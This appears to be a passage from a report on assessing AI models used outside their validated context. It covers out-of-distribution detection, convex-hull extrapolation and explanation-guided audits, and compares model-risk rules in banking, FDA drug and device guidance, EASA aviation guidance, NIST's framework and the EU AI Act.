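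The model may still be right about a flagged input. Deng and colleagues explain that these methods aim to filter out inputs that a model should not judge, which is different from estimating its accuracy on the rest. The tool might read a child's X-ray correctly but miss pneumonia in an adult whose X-ray looks ordinary. The share of flagged inputs is still useful, because if a detector flags 30% of a hospital's X-rays, the original test results are weak evidence of the model's accuracy on that 30%.

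Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, propose that models report whenever they extrapolate, meaning that they judge a case outside the range of their training data. They define this range as the convex hull of the training cases x₁, …, xₙ. A new case x lies inside it if

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ,

where no λ is negative and they add up to 1, so that x is a weighted average of training cases. If x lies outside, a program can find the nearest point in the hull and report how far away it is and in which features.

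The hull accounts for combinations of features. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022), Yousefzadeh and Cao imagine a model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom the Hispanic patients were all between 30 and 40. The model would have to extrapolate for a Hispanic patient aged 50, even though 50 is within the overall age range.

Yousefzadeh and Cao found that about half the test cases in a widely used income dataset and about 15% of patient records in a dataset from the US Department of Veterans Affairs lay outside the hull. They suggested that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, require systems to disclose extrapolation. They did not propose a ban, because some extrapolation is unavoidable and only someone who knows the subject can judge whether it is reasonable.

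One objection is that models with more than 100 features almost always extrapolate, so a report would appear with nearly every decision. Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that many applications use only 10 to 50 features. Their reply applies to patient records but not to X-rays, which have thousands of pixels.

The hull can also include cases unlike any in the training data. If a model was trained on data from babies and adults, a ten-year-old may lie inside the hull even though the data included no children of that age.

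### What explanation adds

An explanation can make all these methods more useful, first by showing which cases to test. If an assessor suspects that the pneumonia tool relies on a scanner mark, the most informative cases are healthy patients whose X-rays have the mark, because a tool that relies on it would tend to diagnose them with pneumonia. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses this idea. It checks whether a model gives the answer associated with a feature more often when the feature is present but that answer is wrong than when the feature is absent.

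Suppose the tool reports pneumonia in 15 of 50 healthy patients with the mark and in 3 of 50 without it. If the mark made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about once in 1,000 such tests. If 2% of healthy patients have the mark, a random sample of 100 healthy patients would contain about two of them, too few to reveal the problem. The explanation lets the assessor learn more from the same number of X-rays.

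An explanation can also help her choose between assumptions about a shift. If the tool looks for a cloudy patch that pneumonia causes, the disease will probably produce the patch about as often at both hospitals, so fewer patches suggest that pneumonia is rarer. If the tool relies on a mark from a scanner, the number of marks depends on how staff use the scanner, so she has no reason to expect the same link with pneumonia at both hospitals. The first tool's miss rate might stay close to the original, but the second tool needs a new test.

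Explanations also make reports of extrapolation easier to interpret. A patient may be older than anyone in the training data, but that matters little if the model hardly uses age or anything that changes with it.

Finally, the assessor can choose safeguards that fit the likely failure. For a tool that relies on a scanner mark, the hospital could track how many X-rays have the mark, send those X-rays to a radiologist and retest the tool before buying new scanners. Monitoring overall accuracy would reveal the problem only after the tool had missed some patients.

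### Choosing what to do

The hospital can refuse the tool, restrict it, run it silently alongside current practice or deploy it with monitoring. In the example, the tool's expected miss rate is 5% plus 25 percentage points times the chance of a shortcut, which equals the radiologists' 15% when that chance is 40%. Above 40%, the hospital should not rely on the tool as it stands, and after an alarm from the better audit, the chance is 75%.

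Restricting the tool's use makes sense if the explanation shows where the tool will fail. If the problem is with portable scanners, the hospital could use the tool only on X-rays from fixed ones. It would still need to check the tool on those X-rays, because the audit may have missed another shortcut.

A clean audit lowers the chance of a shortcut to 12.5%, well below the limit, but a silent run may still be worthwhile. The expected miss rate of 8.1% is an average. The tool probably misses 5% of cases, but there is a one-in-eight chance that it misses 30%. While the hospital waits for 20 pneumonia cases, its radiologists will miss about three, compared with an expected 1.6 if it used the tool. If the silent run shows whether the tool relies on a shortcut, the hospital can expect about 19 fewer misses over the next 1,000 cases than if it had deployed the tool without the run. A hospital that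 sees very few cases would gain much less from waiting.

Deployment with monitoring is reasonable after a good silent run, or when waiting would do more harm than the tool is likely to do. If radiologists missed 35% of cases, the tool would be better even with the shortcut, so no audit for that shortcut could change the decision. The hospital should still decide in advance when to stop using the tool, for example if it misses three of the first 20 cases.

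Monitoring has to include outcomes, because what the inputs mean can change even when the inputs look the same. The tool's mistakes may also go unnoticed, because patients whose X-rays it classifies as clear are less likely to have further tests. To find those mistakes, radiologists would have to reread a random sample of these X-rays.

### Whether invented numbers help

Nobody has counted how many X-ray tools rely on shortcuts, so the assessor's 30% is largely a guess. Putting it through Bayes' rule gives a precise figure that may look like a measurement. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, favour numerical assessments of models that are already built, but they say a good measure should be reliable, meaning that it gives the same value whoever applies it. An estimate that starts from a guess fails this standard, because another assessor might start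 from 10% or 60%.

The assessor can use the whole range instead of picking one number. With the better audit, the expected miss rate is between 5.9% and 13.3% after a clean result, which is below the radiologists' 15%, and between 15.9% and 27.8% after an alarm, which is above it. Two assessors who disagree about the chance of a shortcut could therefore still agree on what to do.

A hospital that adopts the tool to reduce missed cases is acting as if the chance of a shortcut were below 40%, even if nobody has stated that limit. Stating it lets a radiologist or an engineer object that 40% is too low for a tool of this kind, or that the miss rates are wrong. If the tool missed 12% of cases even without a shortcut, perhaps because the hospital's images are poor, the expected miss rate after a clean audit would be 14.3%, barely better than current practice.

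A range too wide to settle the decision can still show what the assessor needs to find out. If the chance of a shortcut may be as high as 60%, a clean audit justifies using the tool only if the audit detects at least 60% of shortcuts. Bolaños and colleagues studied only four shortcuts, which is too few to establish that their method does. The hospital could ask for the audit to be tested on more models with known shortcuts, but if it has 20 old X-rays from its own pneumonia patients, it would learn more by running the tool on those.

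## Risk rules in banking, medicine and aviation

The hospital in the X-ray example had to decide for itself how much evidence was enough, but banks, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers have guidance from their regulators. In all three sectors, the guidance covers how to define a model's purpose, how well people need to understand the model, and what to do when someone wants to use it for something else.

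### Banking

US banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and detect fraud. On 17 April 2026, federal agencies replaced their main guidance on such models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

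SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. This risk depends on the model's assumptions, complexity, data and purpose, and on how much of the bank's business the output affects. The agencies warn that even an accurate, well-designed model can be very risky if a bank misuses it.

The bank itself defines how a model may be used. Developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, which guides their choice of data, methods and tests. Validators then look for limitations and errors and clarify what the model is suitable for.

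Validators also assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), which the Federal Reserve and OCC issued in 2011, states that published research and sound industry practice should generally support the theory behind a model. A bank could meet this standard with a regression that predicts default from a borrower's income and debts, but it would struggle with a neural network that has found its own patterns in thousands of variables.

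In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that examining a model's theory isn't always practical and suggest interpretability measures, or comparison with other models, as alternatives. The 2011 advice on conceptual soundness did not mention interpretability, so this changes the role of explanation. But the agencies do not name any measures or say how faithful to the model they must be. A bank could base its assessment on Shapley values even if another method ranked the model's inputs differently.

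The 2011 guidance had more detailed advice on sensitivity analysis, in which validators change a model's inputs and see how much the output changes. Erasing a scanner mark from an X-ray to see whether a model's output changes is a similar test. The guidance also recommended trying extreme values to find the limits within which the model works. These tests can show how a model would treat an unusual borrower before the bank has any such customers, but not whether those customers would repay their loans.

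The table compares the two versions on the points that matter most for use outside a validated context.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those whose inputs come from expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Conceptual soundness | Research and industry practice should generally support the theory | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining theory |
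| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model, its purpose and its data |
| Use for a new purpose | Monitoring should verify that the extension is valid | Sound practice includes considering further analysis and reviewing controls |
| Use before validation | Banks should record the gap, tell users and managers, and add other controls | Banks should pay more attention to limitations, tell those affected and choose suitable controls |

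SR 26-2 is also explicitly voluntary. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the US Government Accountability Office concluded that SR 11-7, though also issued as guidance, was legally a rule.

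### Extending a credit model

The 2011 guidance describes two ways a bank can end up using a model outside the environment its developers intended. The bank may deliberately apply the model to a new product or market, or market conditions and customers' behaviour may change. SR 26-2 gives less detail on how this happens, but it also treats use beyond a model's purpose as a source of additional uncertainty and risk.

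Suppose a bank has a model of default risk, built from data on car loans to employees, and wants to use it for loans to the self-employed. The model treats regular monthly pay as a sign of low risk. Many self-employed people pay themselves monthly from their own business, so the same entry in their bank records does not show that they have a secure job. An assessor who can read the model can see that it may underestimate the risk of lending to them.

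The explanation doesn't show by how much. To find out, the bank needs to compare predictions with what borrowers do, which SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis. If 3% of borrowers default within two years, the bank would have to make more than 3,300 loans and wait two years to observe 100 defaults. For models that forecast far ahead, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended tracking early warning signs, but not as a substitute for testing the full forecast. In this example, the bank could track missed payments in the first few months.

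In the meantime, the bank can limit the harm by capping the new loans. Both versions recommend this kind of control when a bank uses a model before validating it. Suppose the cap is $10 million and the bank loses half the value of every loan that defaults. It would lose $150,000 if the default rate was 3%, as the model predicted, and $600,000 if it was 12%. The bank can decide whether it could bear the larger loss without knowing which rate is right.

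The explanation still helps the bank choose its controls. The bank could set a lower cap for borrowers who pay themselves, or ask them for tax returns. But neither version of the guidance treats an explanation as a replacement for outcomes analysis. Under SR 26-2, an interpretability measure can take the place of a theory when a bank assesses conceptual soundness, while outcomes analysis remains a separate part of validation. Because the guidance is voluntary, a bank could give an explanation more weight than the agencies suggest.

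The same problem arises when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps the code or data secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that it remains suitable. If the vendor reveals little, the bank may have to rely mainly on outcomes, and it will not yet have those for a new group of customers.

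### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies consider these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for these systems instead. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that the guidance applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. She also called for an assessment of whether the Federal Reserve's AI guidance was fit for the future.

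The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems, and that the bank will have to invent an answer. It also points out that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with its own owner and validator, whereas one AI agent's output often becomes another's input.

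This last objection matters for validation because, if a bank updates the first agent, the second may receive inputs unlike those in its tests, even though nobody has changed the second agent or its purpose. An explanation of either agent alone might not reveal the problem.

Despite the lack of specific guidance, examiners were using existing guidance to question banks about AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June report that relies on unnamed sources. One of the examiners' main concerns was whether systems might exceed what they were meant to do or access. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, announced plans to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

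On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess these systems. It follows an executive order in using the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, including ordinary AI. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) sets out more precise advice on permitted use than SR 26-2. It explains that a bank may record what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it may access and when a person must review its work, and may write these limits in a form it can test. A system approved for internal research may need another review before it is used with customers. Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

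That rule is sensible because a good result from an untested use may be luck. But a system can leave its validated context while staying within its permitted use. Suppose a bank allows an agent to answer questions about mortgages but has tested it only on questions from first-time buyers. If a landlord with six properties asks about a mortgage, the agent is still within its permitted use, but the tests provide little evidence about whether its answer will be right.

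According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), explainability is one of seven factors that help place a use of AI in one of four risk tiers. The others include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. Examiners can use the tiers to decide how closely to look at a system. This is the clearest case in banking where a better explanation might reduce the other evidence examiners want.

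But according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's explainability factor concerns whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal obligations, such as telling rejected applicants why they did not get a loan. A bank could give every rejected applicant an accurate reason, such as "too little regular income", without knowing whether regular income predicts repayment among the self-employed. A high explainability score would therefore be a poor reason to test the model less on new customers.

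The framework also covers systems that change after validation. Steptoe notes that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary between runs or when a vendor updates the model. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the frequency and independence of checks may depend on how fast the system changes and how much harm it could do. Explanations would also need repeating, because an earlier one may describe a version that the bank no longer uses.

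### AI in drug applications

Drug companies have to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that their products are safe, effective and well made. They increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence, and the FDA says it has handled more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on how companies should show that a model's output is credible, meaning that people can trust the model's performance in a particular context of use.

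A context of use is the role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. It is narrower than a general description such as "predicts side effects", because it includes what the company will do with the prediction and what other evidence it will consider. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) sets out the draft's seven steps:

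1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk in the third step combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Companies rate both and combine the ratings in a matrix to find the overall risk, which determines how thorough the evidence of the model's credibility has to be.

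One of the draft's examples is a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for observation after taking it. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model risk is high because the model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high. The model alone would decide who goes home, and a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from medical help.

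The draft's other example is a model that checks how much liquid is in each vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could also harm patients. But the company measures the volume in a sample of vials before releasing them, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is only medium.

Suppose the company in the first example wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the participants sent home will have the reaction. By the rule of three, it would need to see no reactions among about 3 / 0.005 = 600 people whom the model rated as low-risk, which is more people than a small trial could supply.

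An explanation might make the model more believable. If the model relies mainly on kidney function, and laboratory work shows that the kidneys clear the drug from the body, the company has a reason to expect the pattern to hold in new patients. A model that relies on which clinic enrolled the participant would be much more worrying. Companies already have to give some of this information, because the FDA wants to understand how a model reaches its conclusions and asks for its inputs, features and structure, and the reasons for choosing that approach.

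But understanding the model does not change its risk rating. Who goes home would still depend on the model alone, and a mistake could still kill someone. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake determine how much evidence the company needs, and explaining the model lowers neither. The explanation can be part of that evidence, and FDA reviewers might find it persuasive, but the draft does not say how many patients' data it could replace.

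If the evidence is too weak, the company can reduce the model's influence. In the example, a doctor could also examine each participant and keep in hospital anyone who seems at risk. But a busy doctor might simply agree with the model, as the doctors Mansi and Riedl interviewed feared, and the model would then have almost as much influence as before. The company could also gather more data, add other safeguards, change the model or give up the proposed use.

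A company that wants to use the same model for another purpose has to define a new context of use and reassess the risk. Suppose it wants to use the side-effect model to decide which patients may take the drug at home once the drug is approved. The patients would be more varied than those in the trial, and fewer nurses would be watching them. If the company knew that the model relies on kidney function, it would know to include patients with kidney disease in its new tests.

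The FDA invited comments on the draft for 90 days and said it would consider them before finalising the guidance. Such guidance does not bind companies, even in final form, but a company that ignores its recommendations risks reviewers finding its evidence inadequate.

### The engineering standard behind the FDA's scheme

The idea of combining model influence with decision consequence comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The standard covers computational models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on an artificial heart valve. V&V stands for verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly) and validation (checking how well the results match reality).

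Under V&V 40, engineers also judge applicability, or how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use. Engineers may have compared the simulated valve with a real one in a laboratory at normal blood pressure, but want to know how a real valve behaves at very high pressure. They have good reason to extend the results, because the model uses laws of physics that hold at both pressures. They also know what could make the prediction wrong, such as a material that stiffens when stretched.

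A neural network that predicts side effects has no such laws built in. Its equations describe patterns in earlier patients, which may not hold in new ones. Explaining a physical simulation therefore compensates for missing tests better than explaining most AI models does. The FDA's draft uses V&V 40's method for rating risk, but companies cannot assume that their AI models extrapolate as well as simulations do.

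A model that combines the two approaches might use a known equation to describe how quickly the kidneys remove a drug, and a network to estimate only one number in that equation. An assessor could then use pharmacology to judge part of the prediction, but would still need data from the new patients to check the network's estimate.

### Medical devices

Software that diagnoses patients or helps treat them often counts as a medical device under FDA rules. Manufacturers define its intended use when they apply to sell it, and a major change to that use generally requires a new application. Doctors may still use an authorised device off-label, so the rule limits how manufacturers promote the device more than how hospitals use it.

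The FDA published a draft on AI-enabled devices on the same day as its draft on drugs. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to tell users about a device's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limitations, such as having been tested on few children. Hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model would have benefited from this information.

A hospital can use a list of limitations to see where evidence is missing, but the list doesn't supply that evidence. The FDA also gives a fairly modest role to explanations of how a device works. The transparency principles it published in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators call for sharing information about a device's logic when it is available. An opaque device can therefore reach the market if its test results are good enough, which is close to the Validation View.

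### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in defining the conditions in which a model may operate. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as software that advises a pilot, but not fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

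The operational design domain is a central part of the approach. It is the set of conditions in which a machine learning component has to work as intended. The term is also common in work on self-driving cars. For a system that finds the runway in camera images, the domain might cover the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the light, the weather and the runway surface. Developers have to show that their data represent the whole domain, including combinations of conditions.

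Covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of data. If each of the five conditions has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 5% of images in each combination would take about 60 images per combination with no failures, or about 61,000 in total. The images would also have to be independent, so successive frames from one landing would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images.

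An explanation could in principle reduce that number. If engineers found good evidence that the runway surface doesn't affect the network's output, they could treat the four surfaces as one and test 256 combinations with 15,360 images. But they would also need tests to confirm that this holds in fog and darkness. EASA asks for explanations as well as evidence about the data and the network's performance, and has no formula for how much of one can replace the other.

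EASA separates explanations by who needs them. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need to understand how the system works and why it failed. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use in time to act. A clear warning that the system cannot detect the runway well could help a pilot about to land, but a heat map of every image would not.

The system should also monitor whether it stays within its limits during use. EASA's explainability objectives include checking whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, whether outputs stay within acceptable bounds, and the system's confidence level. The crew needs to know when the system leaves these limits, and investigators need a record. Banks and hospitals often discover that a model is outside its validated context only after its results get worse, whereas this monitoring can give a warning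 before any harm occurs.

Such a monitor can only check conditions that its designers listed. The network might mistake a taxiway for a runway even in a picture that is within the limits for distance, light and weather. Explanations could help designers find missing conditions. If heat maps show that the network relies on the painted lines down the centre of a runway, engineers can add worn paint and similar lines on taxiways to the list and test the network on both.

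EASA accepts that people may not be able to explain a network fully. Where explanation and the other evidence leave too much risk, it calls for extra protection, such as a backup system or tighter limits on what the network can do. Like a bank's cap on loans made with an untested model, these measures reduce the harm from errors that nobody can predict.

Testing alone also cannot show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Aviation regulators usually want a failure that could destroy a large aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead combine systems that fail independently. If two such systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

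That calculation is wrong if the same conditions make both systems fail. A network and its backup might depend on the same camera, or two networks with different cameras might both rely on the centre line. Tests in clear weather on well-kept runways would show few failures of either kind. An explanation of what each system relies on could reveal the shared weakness, and engineers could then choose a backup that uses radio signals instead of images.

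## General frameworks and laws for AI risk

Many organisations that use AI, such as employers that screen job applications with it, have no specialist regulator like the FDA or EASA. They rely on general frameworks and laws that cover AI in any sector.

Suppose a company sells a tool that predicts how many months a job applicant would stay. It built and tested the tool on call-centre workers in one EU country, and a customer wants to use it in another. The tool gives lower scores to people whose earlier jobs were short. Most of these people in the first country had chosen to leave, but fixed-term contracts are common in the second, so a short job there often ended only because the contract did.

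### Validity and explanation in NIST's framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a widely used general framework that organisations follow voluntarily. It lists outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve them. In the Playbook's *Measure* section, Measure 2.5 covers limits on generalisation and Measure 2.9 covers explanation.

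Under Measure 2.5, an organisation shows that its system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on how far this holds beyond the conditions in which developers built it. NIST suggests checking three forms of validity:

- Construct validity: the test measures the concept it claims to measure.
- Internal validity: other factors do not distort the relationship under study.
- External validity: the results hold beyond the training conditions.

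If the employer treats the hiring tool's prediction as a sign of commitment, it needs evidence that the tool measures commitment. It also needs to check that people with a history of short jobs leave early for the reason it assumes, and not because the first call centres gave them the worst shifts. Finally, it needs evidence that the pattern holds in the second country.

For this last question, NIST mainly recommends new tests. Elsewhere in the Playbook, it warns that current AI systems do not transfer well outside the environment where they were trained, so organisations will need local evaluations. In the framework, NIST calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. The employer would therefore test the tool on workers in the second country and record how the two countries differ. NIST does not specify how accurate the tool must be or how many workers the test should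 include.

If people still use a system beyond its limits, NIST also suggests logging the inputs, warning users and having a person review what the system does. The employer could have a recruiter check every score in the second country until it has test results.

Under NIST's Measure 2.9, an organisation explains its model and interprets the output in context. NIST recommends inherently interpretable models where possible. Because explanations may not summarise a complex system accurately, it also suggests testing them for fidelity (faithfulness), consistency and robustness, and trying them out on users.

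An explanation of the hiring tool would show that short jobs lower an applicant's score, which would give the employer a reason to ask why people leave jobs in the second country. But none of NIST's suggestions under Measure 2.5 involves an explanation, so an employer could carry out both measures without using one to plan the other.

### Knowledge limits

An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), connects explanation and limits on use more closely. It proposes that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs or processes, that users should understand these reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is confident enough in its output.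 The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, commented on a draft that this principle was perhaps the most important of the four.

Phillips and colleagues give the example of a system that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the system could reply that it cannot find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system could report that and not name a species. In both cases, the user learns why there is no answer.

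The apple is harder to catch than it may seem. Many classifiers compute a score s for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so one with only bird labels divides them among birds, whatever the picture shows. If a picture of a red apple gets scores of 5 for cardinal, 2 for robin and 1 for sparrow, the probability of a cardinal is about 94%. A rule that withholds answers below 80% would let this answer through, so the developers would need a separate check that the picture shows a bird.

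Such a check would not help with the hiring tool. Many applicants in the first country also had short jobs, so an application from the second country would resemble theirs. The tool could produce a high-confidence result and appear to be within its limits, even if that result relied on a wrong assumption about why the applicant had left those jobs.

### Revisions since 2025

NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of this requires a change to the advice on generalisation or explanation. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies, the framework keeps its four functions, and NIST has not issued version 1.1 as a single document.

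In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a critical-infrastructure version of its AI Risk Management Framework. In July, it published draft templates for publicly documenting AI systems, with comments open until 16 September. A buyer could use such documentation to find out where a developer had tested its system.

### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and places most of its duties for high-risk systems on providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have duties. Tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are generally high-risk.

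The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider sets this out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

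If the hiring tool's instructions limit it to the first country, using it in the second is misuse that the provider could easily foresee, because large employers often use the same software in all their offices. If the instructions mention no country, the same use may fall within the intended purpose, even though nobody has tested the tool there. A system's intended purpose can therefore be much wider than its validated context.

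The Act's data rules partly close this gap. Under Article 10, providers must account for the geographical setting in their training and test data, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. A provider that markets its tool for several countries therefore can't simply rely on data from one of them.

The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. It does so because the science behind such inference is weak, and the Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, mention that these systems generalise poorly. A better explanation of how a system read an applicant's face would not exempt it from the ban.

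### What the Act requires by way of explanation

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider has to estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which requires some idea of how often the system will be wrong under each.

But Article 9 ties testing to the intended purpose. If a hiring tool is intended only for the first country, its provider would have to consider the risk of its use in the second but might not have to test it there. An explanation could help the provider estimate that risk by showing that the tool depends on the length of earlier jobs. Article 9 does not require the provider to use explanations for this, but it does treat information for deployers as a way to reduce risk, alongside changes to the system's design.

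Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

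An employer that read such instructions could learn that the provider had tested the hiring tool in only one country, but might not learn what the tool relies on. A provider could also describe how its tool highlights important features without revealing that what those features mean depends on local employment contracts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, notice unexpected performance, override the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

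The experiments with flats and defendants do not strongly support giving explanation this role. A recruiter who sees "short previous jobs" beside a low score may find the reason convincing, especially if she has never worked in the second country.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets out when another company takes over the provider's duties. This happens if the company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, such as when an employer uses a grammar-correction app to rank applicants by their cover letters. It also happens if the company substantially modifies a high-risk system, which can include changing the purpose for which the system was assessed.

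The employer with the grammar app would have to manage the risks, test the app for use in hiring and document the results. The original provider would have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that the app was not to be turned into a high-risk system. That information and access could help the employer find out what the app responds to.

Moving the hiring tool to a second country might not trigger Article 25. If the tool's instructions already cover both countries, its purpose has not changed. If they cover only the first and the employer uses the unmodified tool in the second, the employer breaks its duty to follow the instructions, but it is less clear that the employer becomes the provider. Article 25 therefore depends more on whether the tool's legal purpose has changed than on how well its test results still apply.

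### Recognising unfamiliar inputs in the Fraunhofer catalogue

The Act gives little guidance on how to judge an explanation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) provides more specific criteria. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, created this AI Assessment Catalog for developers and auditors.

An auditor first decides how much harm a lack of transparency could do. If the potential harm is very small, the auditor can skip the detailed transparency checks. Otherwise, the developer chooses criteria for judging explanations and justifies the choice. The suggested criteria include whether an explanation reflects the system accurately, including its errors, and whether it holds for many similar cases. Another criterion is whether the explanation lets users recognise out-of-domain data, meaning kinds of input the system was not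 meant to receive.

Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects diseases such as cataracts in close-up photographs of eyes. An explanation method highlights the areas that matter for the prediction. A picture of another part of the body would be outside the model's domain, while a new patient's eye would be within it, even though the model has not seen that eye before.

In this example, users hardly need the explanation, because they can see that the picture shows a hand rather than an eye. They would need more help with an eye photographed by an unfamiliar camera whose lighting changes how cataracts look. A heat map might still highlight the lens, where cataracts form, and give users no reason to doubt the result. Poretschkin and colleagues accept that people may struggle to recognise unfamiliar data in many other applications, such as those that process raw sensor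 readings.

The criterion is still useful because an auditor can test it. She could show users a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without explanations, and count how many of the unfamiliar ones they recognise. For the hiring tool, she could include applications from the second country. If recruiters trusted the scores for those applications as much as any others, the explanation would have failed.

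### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) starts from the claim that an organisation uses to justify a decision, whereas NIST, the Act and the Fraunhofer catalogue focus on the system. It proposes that the organisation prepare a "Validity Case", which sets out the claim, the evidence for it and the limits on its use. The organisation would have three duties: to support its claim, to rely on the claim only as far as the evidence allows, and to let people challenge and correct the result.

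Mukundan and colleagues base their proposal, which is not law, partly on *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They argue that if the right protects people's dignity and autonomy, an organisation should have to justify what it infers about them as well as how it obtained their data.

One example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. Its managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is claiming that the applicant is likely to leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment. A test of the model's predictions supports at most the first of these claims.

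More data of the same kind may not settle what a score means. Let o be everything the employer observes, including how long people stayed, and z a hidden quality such as diligence. Any assumption q about how the two are related gives

p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o).
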